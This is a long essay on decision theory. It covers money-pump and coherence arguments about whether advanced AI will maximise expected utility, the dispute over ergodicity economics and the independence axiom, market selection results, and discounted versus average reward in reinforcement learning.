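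Someone who foresees all three offers can stop at C, knowing that the second swap would lead to the third. But Gustafsson has a version that works even against people with foresight. The dean first offers to settle on A for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the academic refuses that too, the academic will choose between C and A. The academic would take C in that last choice, so they would accept B one step earlier, since they prefer B to C. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B, and the academic prefers A to B even with $20 less. So they pay, although they could have had A for nothing by turning down every offer.

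The loss here is certain and happens in one meeting, so neither a time average nor an ensemble average plays any part. The same is true of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against their stated probabilities. If the model gives event Eᵢ a probability of p(Eᵢ) and the bettor stakes bᵢ on it (a negative stake is a bet against), this profit is

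L(p) = max over b of min over states ω of Σ bᵢ × (1[Eᵢ happens in ω] − p(Eᵢ)), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Suppose a model gives heads 60% and tails 70%. A bettor who stakes half a unit against each wins 0.15 units however the coin lands. Let L(p) be the most that a bettor with limited stakes can guarantee winning against the stated probabilities p. Bruno de Finetti proved that L(p) is zero exactly when those probabilities fit some probability measure. L(p) is calculated from the bettor's minimum winnings across states, whereas an expectation would use a weighted sum.

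Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives a money pump against violations of independence. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. In the pump, a fair coin decides whether such a person gets to play, and a switch, initially set to the sure million, decides which option they play for. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lets them play, they pay another penny to move it back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, they lose one penny if the coin ends the game and two if it doesn't. A person who sticks to their original plan avoids this sure loss, but philosophers dispute whether a rational agent can do that.

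There is no true money pump against agents that violate continuity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes the nearest thing to one, in which an agent that won't accept any risk, however small, of some bad outcome will pay the same penny to remove a 10% risk or a 0.01% risk. The penny does remove a risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss, though paying it may look foolish. This matters for agents that can be ruined, because an agent that treats an absorbing state as infinitely bad violates continuity, and the money-pump argument doesn't show that this violation leads to a sure loss.

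### From money pumps to predictions about AI

Yudkowsky uses these demonstrations to say what a very capable AI would look like. He argues that perfect coherence may require too much computation, but that if people can't see a machine wasting resources, they will be able to describe its behaviour with probabilities and utilities. Bales breaks arguments of this kind into three premises: an agent that violates an axiom is exploitable, advanced AI won't be exploitable, and knowing that an AI will act as if maximising expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

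The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes what these writers need. Dominated choices don't appear in Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Dutch book theorems do involve them, but constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but that theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments do link the axioms to dominated choices, but only with further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

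Thornley's main example is completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, and the agent still isn't an expected-utility maximiser, because its preferences are incomplete.

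Thornley seems right about the theorems. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the demonstrations are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". Thornley's objection doesn't concern time averages, but it does separate the mathematics from the prediction. The prediction needs extra premises about which trades an agent will meet and what happens to it afterwards, and those premises could include an ergodicity assumption even if the theorems don't.

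### Peters's charge and the economists' reply

Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, argues that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Someone making a financial decision wants to know how fast their own fortune will grow. An expected value instead averages over copies of that person in parallel universes, which has a physical meaning only if the copies can pool their winnings. In Peters's view, economists noticed that people don't maximise expected wealth and added psychology to the theory to account for it, when they should have asked whether wealth was ergodic.

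Peters instead proposes finding a function v of wealth whose growth rate is ergodic, and maximising that rate. The function is wealth itself when gains add and the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. Because the growth rate is ergodic, its time average equals its expected value, so v has the same role in the equations as a utility function.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that only this last step uses ergodicity, so the assumption belongs to Peters's theory and not to expected utility. Expected utility ranks probability distributions, and it applies even to a choice that one person makes once. Nobody has to receive the expected utility, just as nobody who flips a coin for $100 receives $50.

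The economists are right about the theorem. Utility can even be a function of a time average. Suppose the agent in the two-room example can skip the coin toss and enter a third room, which pays 0.45 points per step forever. If its utility is its own long-run average, it takes the coin toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.45 for the third room. If its utility is the square root of that average, it chooses the third room, because the coin toss still has an expected utility of 0.5 but the third room's is now about 0.67. Both agents maximise expected utility and care only about time averages, although rewards under the coin toss aren't ergodic.

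Peters and Hulme make a stronger version of the charge in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*. An investor can borrow without interest to buy an asset with a drift of μ = 5% a year and a volatility of σ = 20%. Wealth in a typical run grows fastest if the investor holds μ/σ² = 1.25 times their wealth in the asset. An expected-utility maximiser with power utility and risk aversion η holds μ/(ησ²) instead. With η = 0.4 that is 3.125 times wealth, and wealth in a typical run shrinks by about 4% a year. More wealth always means more utility, so Peters and Hulme conclude that maximising expected utility is a bad way to get utility.

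They are right about almost every run, but Samuelson's answer to Kelly's followers applies here too. The extra utility can also be small, as the case η = 2 shows. With initial wealth of 1, this investor's utility is 1 − 1/x, where x is wealth, so it can never exceed 1. The investor holds 0.625 times wealth in the asset. After 200 years the median outcome has a utility of 0.991, against 0.998 for the position that grows fastest. But rare runs with heavy losses reduce this investor's expected utility from the fastest-growing position to exactly zero, the same as holding cash.

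Doctor and colleagues also argue against using growth rates to guide choice. In their example, an agent starts with $10,000 and plays three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10^(−200,000). A has the higher average growth rate, but it leaves a small fraction of a cent, while B leaves $10 million with a probability of 99.97%. Nearly everybody would choose B. The example depends on the small number of rounds, since B's chance of avoiding disaster doesn't fall below one half until about 6,900 rounds. It is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, because an agent with that utility function would also choose A. Expected utility theory avoids the objection only because it doesn't tell anybody to have that utility function.

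### Where an average can still enter

Expected utility avoids the charge because utility can be assigned to anything, including a whole life. That freedom makes behaviour hard to predict. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent need not be the victim of a money pump, since it might value a banana most at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. *What do coherence arguments actually prove* credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the general point that an agent with preferences over entire histories of the universe can display any behaviour. Predicting anything requires restricting the utility function, and a convenient restriction is to make utility linear in money, reward or lives.

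Yudkowsky warns against doing this with money, saying that $5 million needn't be worth five times as much as $1 million. But one of his own examples has a similar problem. A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. Yudkowsky argues that the administrator must act as if each life had a consistent price, or else moving money around would save more people. One option is $10,000 of hygiene training that saves "an expected 100 lives", which he treats as a certain 100. If the training prevents many separate infections, the law of large numbers makes that reasonable. If it works everywhere or nowhere, moving money towards it saves more lives on average but may save fewer in fact, so an administrator who avoids it isn't making a dominated choice.

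It is also a mistake to apply the theorem to one bet at a time when the agent is choosing a policy. Suppose someone with $1,000 needs $1,500 by tomorrow for an operation, and can stake everything on the 1.5-or-0.6 coin toss. A single toss gives a 50% chance of the operation. Committing to two tosses gives only 25%, because one head and one tail leave $900. If the operation costs $2,250, one toss cannot raise enough, but two still give a 25% chance. The blog post *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* points out that expected utility can value either one gamble or a whole sequence, depending on which the person is choosing, while Peters's criterion seems not to distinguish one toss from a committed pair. The growth rate per round is the same negative number in both cases, so a growth maximiser would refuse to bet and go without the operation.

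The same difficulty affects an experiment that Peters cites. Researchers in Copenhagen gave 18 people about $150 in each of two settings, and 312 choices between gambles in each. The gambles added or subtracted fixed sums in one setting and multiplied wealth in the other. Everyone chose more cautiously when the gambles multiplied wealth. Peters takes this as evidence against expected utility, which he says predicts that a person's utility function stays the same. But Doctor and colleagues point out that the researchers fitted utility to each round as though participants received the money at once, when they received only a final sum that depended on ten rounds drawn at random. Expected utility should apply to that final sum, and a single utility function over it can recommend different choices in the two settings. Doctor and colleagues also think people may have been more cautious because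 compounding made the odds harder to judge. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that expected utility assumes ergodicity.

The third place is the step from "this agent loses money" to "agents like this won't exist". An agent that loses a few pennies might notice and fix its preferences. But Gustafsson also describes a pump in which a single trade costs over $1 million, and an agent with less than that could be ruined by one mistake and never get to learn from it. Its designers might learn, but then the correction happens through which agents remain in a population rather than through one agent improving over time.

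### Does selection favour coherent agents?

Many people who accept Thornley's point still expect some pressure towards coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes this view, while denying that advanced AI must be coherent. Bales agrees that developers will work hard to make systems competent, but doubts that this will remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce a cyclic ranking even if each member's preferences are transitive. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, and fixing it takes effort that could go into, say, understanding financial markets.

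Evidence on whether current language models are coherent is mixed, and Andrews considers the question contested. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but fewer when models did more reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfied expected-utility axioms, but Ajayi and colleagues (2026) then found substantial incoherence in stress tests.

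Economists have studied a similar claim about markets for decades, namely that competition leaves only rational traders. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, survey the results, including their own from 1992. A simplified version of that model is a betting pool. Each trader reinvests everything and puts a fraction α(s) of their wealth on each state s. Those who backed the state that occurs share the pool in proportion to their stakes. The ratio of two traders' wealth is therefore multiplied each round by α₁(s)/α₂(s), and the logarithm of the ratio drifts at an average rate of

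Σ p(s) × ln[α₁(s)/α₂(s)],

where p(s) is the true probability of s. No fixed split does better than α = p, which is the Kelly rule for this market. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a trader who puts 60% on heads gains on one who puts 55% on heads by about 0.5% a round, and doubles their relative wealth in about 136 rounds.

A risk-neutral trader who knows the odds does much worse. If a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents, this trader bets everything on heads and is left with nothing after the first tails. The trader who wrongly bets as if the chance were 55% is still in the market. Blume and Easley (1992) showed that the market selects for the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, and that some rational traders lose out to traders whose rules aren't rational. This partly supports Peters, because growth along a single run decides who survives in this market, and obeying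 the axioms doesn't guarantee survival.

The result changes if traders also choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study economies with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible contingency. Survival then depends only on traders' beliefs and discount factors, not on their attitudes to risk. A trader with false beliefs gives practically no weight to the sequence of events that actually occurs, and sells their consumption in it to somebody who thinks it likely. If discount factors are equal, traders with correct beliefs survive. But all these traders maximise expected utility from the start, so the theorem shows which beliefs win among coherent agents, not that competition removes incoherent ones. Blume and Easley later showed that their survival conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

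With incomplete markets, even traders with correct beliefs may not survive. If irrational optimists push up the price of an asset, rational traders may sensibly decide to save less and consume more now, and their share of wealth then shrinks towards zero. Firms can fail for a related reason. In a model by Dutta and Radner, a firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends pays out everything above some level of reserves. This is exactly what its owners want, but a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm, and other firms will outlive it. Suppose its reserves cover four bad years in a row but not five, one good year refills them, and each year has an independent 20% chance of being bad. Bankruptcy is then certain eventually, although the average wait is about 3,900 years.

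Blume and Easley cite the economist Tjalling Koopmans's complaint about arguments of this kind. If we believe in profit maximisation because the market selects against firms that depart from it, then "we should postulate that basis itself", meaning the selection process, and work out what it favours. The same advice applies to AI. A developer who keeps whichever system has the best average score over thousands of parallel trials is selecting for an ensemble average, and may keep a system that does badly in most trials. If systems instead have to stay solvent on their own for years, the survivors will be the ones that avoid ruin, whether or not their preferences are complete.

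## Agents that maximise growth and the independence axiom

In Blume and Easley's betting pool, the traders whose share of wealth grows fastest end up with nearly all the money, whether or not their preferences obey the axioms of expected utility. Ergodicity economics goes further and treats growth along a single run as the aim of rational choice. Some of its supporters think that an agent with this aim violates the independence axiom, and that nobody can exploit the violation. Such an agent would be a counterexample to the claim that only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated choices.

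### The growth rule

Under Peters's growth rule, an agent maximises the expected change per unit of time in f, an increasing function of wealth chosen so that its changes are ergodic. Ergodicity economists call f the ergodicity transformation.

Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, explains how to find f when wealth changes continuously, using a condition from Peters and Gell-Mann. Suppose wealth x follows

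dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW,

where a(x) is the average drift, b(x) is the size of the random shocks, and dW is a shock with mean zero and variance dt. By Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes, f(x) has a drift of af′ + ½b²f″ and shocks of size bf′. Its changes have the same distribution at every moment if both of these are constants, say α and β. The condition on the shocks gives f′ = β/b, and substituting this into the drift gives

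a(x) = (α/β) b(x) + ½ b(x) b′(x).

If neither drift nor shocks depend on wealth, f is wealth itself, and if both are proportional to wealth, f is the logarithm. In an intermediate case, with drift a = √x + ¼ and shocks b = √x, f is 2√x. An economist might think an agent in that situation had square-root utility when it was only trying to grow its wealth as fast as possible.

Many ordinary situations don't meet the condition. If someone earns a salary of s a year and keeps their savings in shares, their wealth x has a drift of s + μx and shocks of size σx. When the shocks are proportional to x, the drift has to be as well, so no f meets the condition unless the salary is zero.

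The blog post *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* objects that the procedure is ad hoc, because Peters seems to find something that can be averaged over time and then declare that people should maximise it. The mathematics is a partial answer, because once we have chosen wealth as the quantity, and the condition holds, f′ = β/b fixes f apart from its zero and unit. But it doesn't show why anyone should care about wealth. The agent also has to represent its situation as a game that repeats for ever, which is awkward when every possible course of its life ends in death.

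### Do people adapt to the dynamics?

The growth rule predicts that people will be risk-neutral when gains add and will act as if they had logarithmic utility when gains multiply. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) gives the full results of the Copenhagen experiment that Peters cites as evidence. On each of two days, the 18 participants first watched nine images change their wealth, more than 300 times in all, to learn what each one did. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner (about $65). On the other they multiplied wealth by between about a half and about two. Participants then chose between pairs of images, knowing that a fair coin would pick one image from the chosen pair.

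Meder and colleagues measured caution with η, the risk-aversion parameter of power utility. The growth rule predicts that η will be 0 when gains add and 1 when they multiply. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively. On average, η rose by 1.001 from the additive to the multiplicative setting, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17.

The raw choices fit the prediction less well. Linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices. Participants took the logarithmic option in 72% of these when gains multiplied and 49% when gains added, so in the additive case they showed no real preference for the linear option that the growth rule recommends.

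Besides their objection about the final payout, Doctor and colleagues point out that limits on winnings kept the changes from being fully additive or multiplicative. They say the rival model labelled "prospect theory" left out probability weighting, which makes it a special case of expected utility with an unusual utility function.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), including Peters, tried to fix several problems with the original experiment in a preregistered replication with 58 people, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. Participants could always see their wealth, and each of their 160 choices per session changed it immediately. The group estimate of η rose from 0.10 to 1.06 when gains multiplied. All 58 individual estimates rose too, although the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average and so makes people look more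 alike than they are. Skjold and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, in which people became more cautious under compounding only if they had to decide quickly.

The shift is probably real, but a single utility function could produce it if applied to final wealth, as Doctor and colleagues say it should be. Suppose the function is logarithmic. When gains multiply, each round adds its own term to the logarithm of final wealth, so the participant treats every round logarithmically. When gains add, a participant who expects to finish with several thousand points will treat a change of 400 points almost linearly.

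### Hammond's argument for independence

Even if people follow the growth rule, it may not be rational to do so. *On The Independence Axiom* (Kendiukhov, 2026) defends the rule by arguing against the independence axiom, which it compares to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove that postulate, then found that consistent geometries are possible without it.

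Kendiukhov thinks the best opposing argument is a result that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent that makes decisions in stages must satisfy independence if it is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. A dynamically consistent agent carries out whatever plan it chose at the start. An agent is consequentialist, in Hammond's sense, if its choice at each stage depends only on what can still happen.

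We can see why from an agent that follows Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = p². It prefers a sure $40 to a 60% chance of $100, which it values at 0.36 × 100 = $36. In a second case, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets $100 (heads) or makes that choice (tails). If it plans to take the $40, it is sure of at least $40 and has a 50% chance of $60 more, so it values this plan at 40 + 0.25 × 60 = $55. If it plans to gamble, it has an 80% chance of $100, so it values this plan at 0.64 × 100 = $64. It therefore plans to gamble. But once the coin has landed tails, only the original choice is left, and a consequentialist agent takes the $40.

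A dealer can charge this agent a dollar before the toss to swap the $40 for the gamble, and another dollar after tails to swap back. The agent can lose money even if it foresees its own choices. If it knows it will take the $40 after tails, it will pay $5 before the toss to have that option removed, since $64 less $5 is still more than $55. Yet it could have had the gamble for free by choosing it after tails. Kendiukhov originally wrote that agents who plan around their own future choices are immune to money pumps, but added a correction when Thornley pointed out that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free.

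The agent could also stick to its plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent gambles after tails and pays nobody, although it would have taken the $40 if it had faced the same choice in isolation. It is dynamically consistent but not consequentialist, so Hammond's result doesn't apply to it.

### Kendiukhov's case for the growth maximiser

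Kendiukhov argues that an agent following the growth rule is resolute in this sense. It evaluates a whole wealth process, picks a strategy such as the Kelly rule, and carries it out. The function it applies to wealth depends on the process, so its preference between two gambles can depend on what they are combined with, which violates independence. But because the agent never departs from its plan, nobody can charge it for changing its mind.

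Part of this argument's appeal comes from an example about safety nets. Kendiukhov says that if a package includes €10 million, the agent can take the riskier of two gambles, but if it includes only €5, the agent should take the safer one. That would be sensible if the agent received the €10 million as well as the result of the gamble. But the independence axiom is about mixtures, in which the agent gets either the €10 million or the gamble, so an agent that faces the gamble doesn't have the €10 million to fall back on.

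Kendiukhov also appeals to the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of €1 million removed from both options, so these preferences violate independence. Kendiukhov considers them a reasonable response to each option as a whole. But as one commenter noticed, people choose the safer option when the shared 89% chance pays €1 million and the riskier one when it pays nothing, which is the opposite of what the safety-net reasoning implies.

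The growth rule doesn't predict the Allais pattern. An agent with logarithmic utility for its total wealth chooses the gamble with a chance of €5 million both times, unless its other wealth is less than about ten cents.

Kendiukhov's argument about unknown odds mistakes a linear function for a concave one. Imagine an urn of 60 black and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Kendiukhov claims that a gambler whose wealth compounds should prefer an urn known to be half black, because the growth rate p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) is concave in the probability p. For a fixed stake f, the growth rate is linear in p, so its average over all the possible urns equals the growth rate of the half-black urn. If the gambler can learn the proportions and adjust the stake, the unknown urn is better. At even money the half-black urn offers no growth, whereas the log wealth of a gambler who learned which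 of 61 equally likely urns they faced would grow by about 0.2 a round on average.

### Is it only logarithmic utility in a changed environment?

One commenter asks how the growth-maximising agent can violate independence when an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would behave the same way. With the same utility function throughout, the expected-utility maximiser follows the Kelly rule when gains multiply and treats small bets almost linearly when gains add. Kendiukhov replies that the two agents behave differently when gains add, because the growth rule is then exactly linear.

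Kendiukhov is right that an agent following the growth rule differs from one with logarithmic utility, as a single bet shows. An agent with $100 is offered an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50. If gains add, an agent following the growth rule calculates the expected change, ½ × 60 − ½ × 50 = $5, and accepts. An agent with logarithmic utility compares ln 100 with ½ ln 160 + ½ ln 50 ≈ ln 89.4, and refuses. It would accept only if it had more than $300.

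It isn't clear that the growth maximiser does better. Its average gain is $5 a round only if it can go on betting, and two losses at the start would leave it with nothing. If it has to stop once it can't cover a loss, it has about a 75% chance of eventually stopping. The commenter similarly says that when bets are large relative to wealth, the logarithmic agent may be more faithful to the goal of long-run growth.

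A growth maximiser satisfies the independence axiom both when gains add and when they multiply. It maximises expected wealth in the first case and the expected logarithm of wealth in the second. With $100, it accepts an even chance of $160 or $50 when gains add and refuses it when they multiply. These choices don't violate independence because the agent faces different prospects in each case. After two rounds of the additive bet, it would have $220, $110 or nothing. If it instead gained 60% or lost 50% each time, it would have $256, $80 or $25.

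Kendiukhov warns that people can protect the independence axiom from any evidence by redescribing the outcomes, for example by counting "nothing, plus the disappointment of having missed a sure million" as different from "nothing". This is a fair complaint about some defences of the axiom, but here the amounts of money differ, so nobody needs to add feelings to the outcomes to tell them apart.

### Lotteries the growth rule cannot rank

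Another commenter thinks the agent violates completeness instead. Suppose one process adds $5 a round and another multiplies wealth by 1.02. The growth rule measures the first in dollars per round and the second in percent per round, with no way to convert between them. The first process adds more per round at a wealth of $100, but the second adds more at $1,000. Kendiukhov replies that the agent should use a different transformation for each lottery. This gives every lottery a score, but it doesn't address the commenter's objection that the scores are in different units.

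The same gap undermines Kendiukhov's example of an independence violation, in which two packages share a component C. If C compounds, the agent applies the logarithm to the whole package and prefers one gamble, and if C is additive, it uses the identity and prefers the other. But if a single coin toss decides whether the agent's wealth will change additively or compound from then on, its long-run growth depends on the toss, as in the two-room example. No single transformation turns both processes into steady growth at the same rate, so the growth rule as stated does not cover the mixture.

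One could add a convention that the agent uses the logarithm whenever any part of a package compounds. The agent would then violate independence, but a dealer could also take its money. Suppose it has $100 and faces a coin toss, where heads leads to compounding and tails leads to the additive bet on winning $60 or losing $50. Before the toss, it uses the logarithm and pays $1 to drop the bet. After tails, only additive gains are left, so it pays another $1 to get the bet back. To avoid the second payment, it has to be resolute, meaning that it sticks to the plan it made before the toss.

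### Gustafsson's dilemma

Thornley objects that Kendiukhov hasn't dealt with Gustafsson's argument against resolute choice. When it's time to carry out a plan, the agent may prefer to do something else. If it follows the plan anyway, it acts against its own preferences, which looks irrational. If it changes its preferences to suit the plan, it no longer shows that its original preferences can be rational. Buchak's agent is in this position after tails, when it has to pass up $40 for a gamble it values at $36.

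Kendiukhov answers that a growth maximiser neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. It cares about growth over its entire run, and the same strategy best satisfies that preference at every stage.

This is correct for the Kelly gambler. The logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of current wealth plus its future changes, so past results and missed branches don't affect which stake is best now. But such an agent is both consequentialist and dynamically consistent, so by Hammond's result it satisfies independence. A commenter had asked Kendiukhov for a case in which fresh evaluation would lead a growth maximiser away from its plan. The convention about mixed packages provides one, but there the agent wants the bet back after tails, so it faces Gustafsson's dilemma like any other resolute agent. Kendiukhov hasn't described an agent that both violates independence and avoids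 the dilemma.

### The logarithm of zero

The growth rule also gives the wrong answer in the example from Doctor and colleagues, where an agent with $10,000 must choose between process A, which is sure to leave it with almost nothing, and process B, which has a better than 99.9% chance of making it rich. To base 10, A changes the logarithm of wealth by −3 a round, and B changes it on average by

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19.

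The agent therefore picks A. This happens because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If the bad outcome in B left exactly nothing, its logarithm would be −∞, which would outweigh everything else at any probability above zero. Doctor and colleagues use a factor of 10^(−200,000) instead of zero, which has much the same effect. The agent picks A only if the factor is below about 10^(−40,000). If the agent counted any amount under a cent as a cent, the worst first-round outcome for its $10,000 would be a factor of 10^(−6), and it would choose B.

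A floor of one cent may be reasonable for money, but using one means accepting that the agent shouldn't simply maximise the expected logarithm. Without a floor, if every available option carries some chance of losing everything, the agent values them all at −∞ and can't choose between them.

### Lawson's and Wheeler's axioms

Lawson and Wheeler have each tried to give growth maximisation an axiomatic basis, and neither drops independence. Lawson keeps completeness, transitivity, an Archimedean axiom (a form of continuity) and an independence axiom, but applies them to whole wealth processes. He adds monotonicity, under which a process that never yields less wealth than another is at least as good, and an ergodicity axiom, under which the agent ranks processes by the long-run growth rate of some transformation f of wealth. The process determines f, whereas in expected utility theory an agent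 can have any utility function. Lawson's version of ergodicity economics therefore has one more axiom than expected utility theory, while Kendiukhov's has one fewer.

Lawson only sketches the main proof, and his axioms conflict when wealth compounds. He mixes processes by dividing money between them in a portfolio, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed lotteries by probability. Suppose three processes grow by 5%, 3% and 1% a year. The Archimedean axiom requires some portfolio of the first and third to be worse than the second. But any money in the 5% process eventually outgrows the rest, so every such portfolio has a long-run growth rate of 5% and is better than the second process.

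An analogous condition for portfolios also fails if the investor rebalances every round. Suppose one asset multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails, and a second does the reverse on the same coin flip. The second asset alone shrinks in a typical run, so cash is better. But a half-and-half mix of the two assets grows by a certain 5% a round, while a half-and-half mix of cash and the first asset doesn't grow in a typical run. This is the ordinary benefit of diversification, and it doesn't violate the original axiom, which is about lotteries.

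Another odd consequence of the ergodicity axiom is that an agent that loses 90% of its wealth today is no worse off by its own standard, provided its wealth then grows by the same 5% a year as it would have without the loss. The long-run growth rate is the same in both cases, so the agent would have no reason to object if a dealer took the 90%. Lawson acknowledges the general problem that the theory relies on an infinite-time limit, which nobody lives long enough to reach.

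Wheeler (2025), in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*, starts from a theory about which sets of gambles an agent can coherently accept. In the standard version, the agent rejects sure losses and accepts any gamble that can't lose. If it accepts a gamble, it must also accept any positive multiple of it, and if it accepts two gambles, it must accept their sum. Wheeler had already loosened the rule about multiples to allow for non-linear utility. Here he replaces the sum with

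f ⊕ g = (1 + f)(1 + g) − 1,

where f and g are rates of return. Returns of 10% and 20% then combine to give 32%.

A gamble that gains 25% or loses 20% with equal chances shows the reason for the change. One gain and one loss cancel out, so an agent that cares about growth is only just willing to accept it. Adding two such gambles on the same coin gives a gain of 50% or a loss of 40%, which makes wealth shrink in a typical run. Wheeler's operation instead gives a gain of 56.25% or a loss of 36%, and these cancel out again.

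Under this operation, the log returns ln(1 + f) add up. In the simplest case, Wheeler's agent accepts a gamble if its expected log return is at least zero. This rule is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so the independence axiom still holds. Wheeler requires f to be greater than −1, which rules out total loss and keeps the logarithm finite. This doesn't exclude Doctor and colleagues' process B, in which wealth never quite reaches zero.

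### Geometric rationality and updatelessness

Kendiukhov cites in support a 2022 comment by the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, who calls the concept of expected utility maximisation a mistake. Garrabrant says that every argument for it he knows of assumes or implies that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds where it would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. It chooses a single policy covering all possible observations, and judges each action by what it contributes to that policy.

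This might matter when a parent has one car to give to one of two children. The parent thinks giving it to the son would be as good as giving it to the daughter, but that tossing a coin would be better than either because it is fairer. Independence forbids this preference, because it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them. Garrabrant's geometric rationality, which uses geometric means in some places where expected utility theory uses arithmetic ones, can accommodate the preference. If the son gets the car with probability p, the geometric mean of the children's chances is √(p(1 − p)), which is ½ for a fair toss and 0 if either child is certain to get the car.

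Suppose the daughter wins the coin toss. A parent who considers only what can still happen faces the same choice as before the toss, and would rather toss again than give her the car. An updateless parent still gives weight to the chance the son had, and gives the daughter the car.

Kendiukhov thinks that growth maximisers are updateless about their wealth in the same way. But the Kelly gambler takes a geometric mean of wealth W across outcomes, exp(E[ln W]), which ranks gambles in the same order as E[ln W]. That is an expected utility, so what would have happened on tails has no bearing on the best action after heads. The parent works out each child's chances and then takes a geometric mean across people, and this second step breaks independence. Garrabrant's argument is a serious challenge to the axiom, but it doesn't depend on whether wealth is ergodic.

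Defenders of the axiom can reply that the parent cares about holding a fair toss, so the toss is part of the outcome. Benja Fallenstein made this reply in a 2012 defence of expected utility, which imagines a genie choosing among complete plans for every situation. Kendiukhov objects that the genie stands outside time, while real agents face their decisions one after another. Yet resolute and updateless agents also choose among complete plans, and Kendiukhov praises the growth maximiser for evaluating its whole trajectory as one object. Kendiukhov can't consistently endorse this way of choosing and also fault the genie for it.

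## Discounted and average reward in reinforcement learning

Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning also need a way to compare long runs. Some tasks, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end, and the total reward over an endless run is usually infinite. Engineers can make the total finite by giving later rewards less weight, or use the average reward per step instead. The two methods are closely related under one assumption about the environment.

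### Two ways to score an endless run

The discounted return of a run is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The discounted value of a state, v(s), is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts there and follows a given policy. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 100, and a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

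The average reward of a policy from state s is

g(s) = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

Average-reward reinforcement learning gives every step the same weight, as a time average does, but Baumann and colleagues point out that it "still takes an expected value". In the two-room example, the expected average reward is ½, although no run averages ½. An agent that maximises average reward is therefore risk-neutral about its own long-run average.

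### An identity that removes the discount factor

Let d be a stationary distribution of the policy's Markov chain, P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′, and r(s) the expected reward for the next step from s. Write R = Σ d(s)r(s) for the mean reward under d and J = Σ d(s)v(s) for the mean discounted value. The value of a state is its next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows:

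v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)v(s′), summed over s′.

Multiplying by d(s) and adding up over all states gives

J = R + γ Σ [Σ d(s)P(s, s′)] v(s′),

with the inner sum over s and the outer sum over s′. Because d is stationary, the bracket equals d(s′), so the last sum is J again. Hence J = R + γJ, or

J = R/(1 − γ).

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-state loop in which the agent moves from A to B to C and back to A, earning 3 points each time it leaves A. Its average reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values of A, B and C are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96, and their mean is 10. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 101, 99 and 100, and their mean is 100. In both cases the mean equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ.

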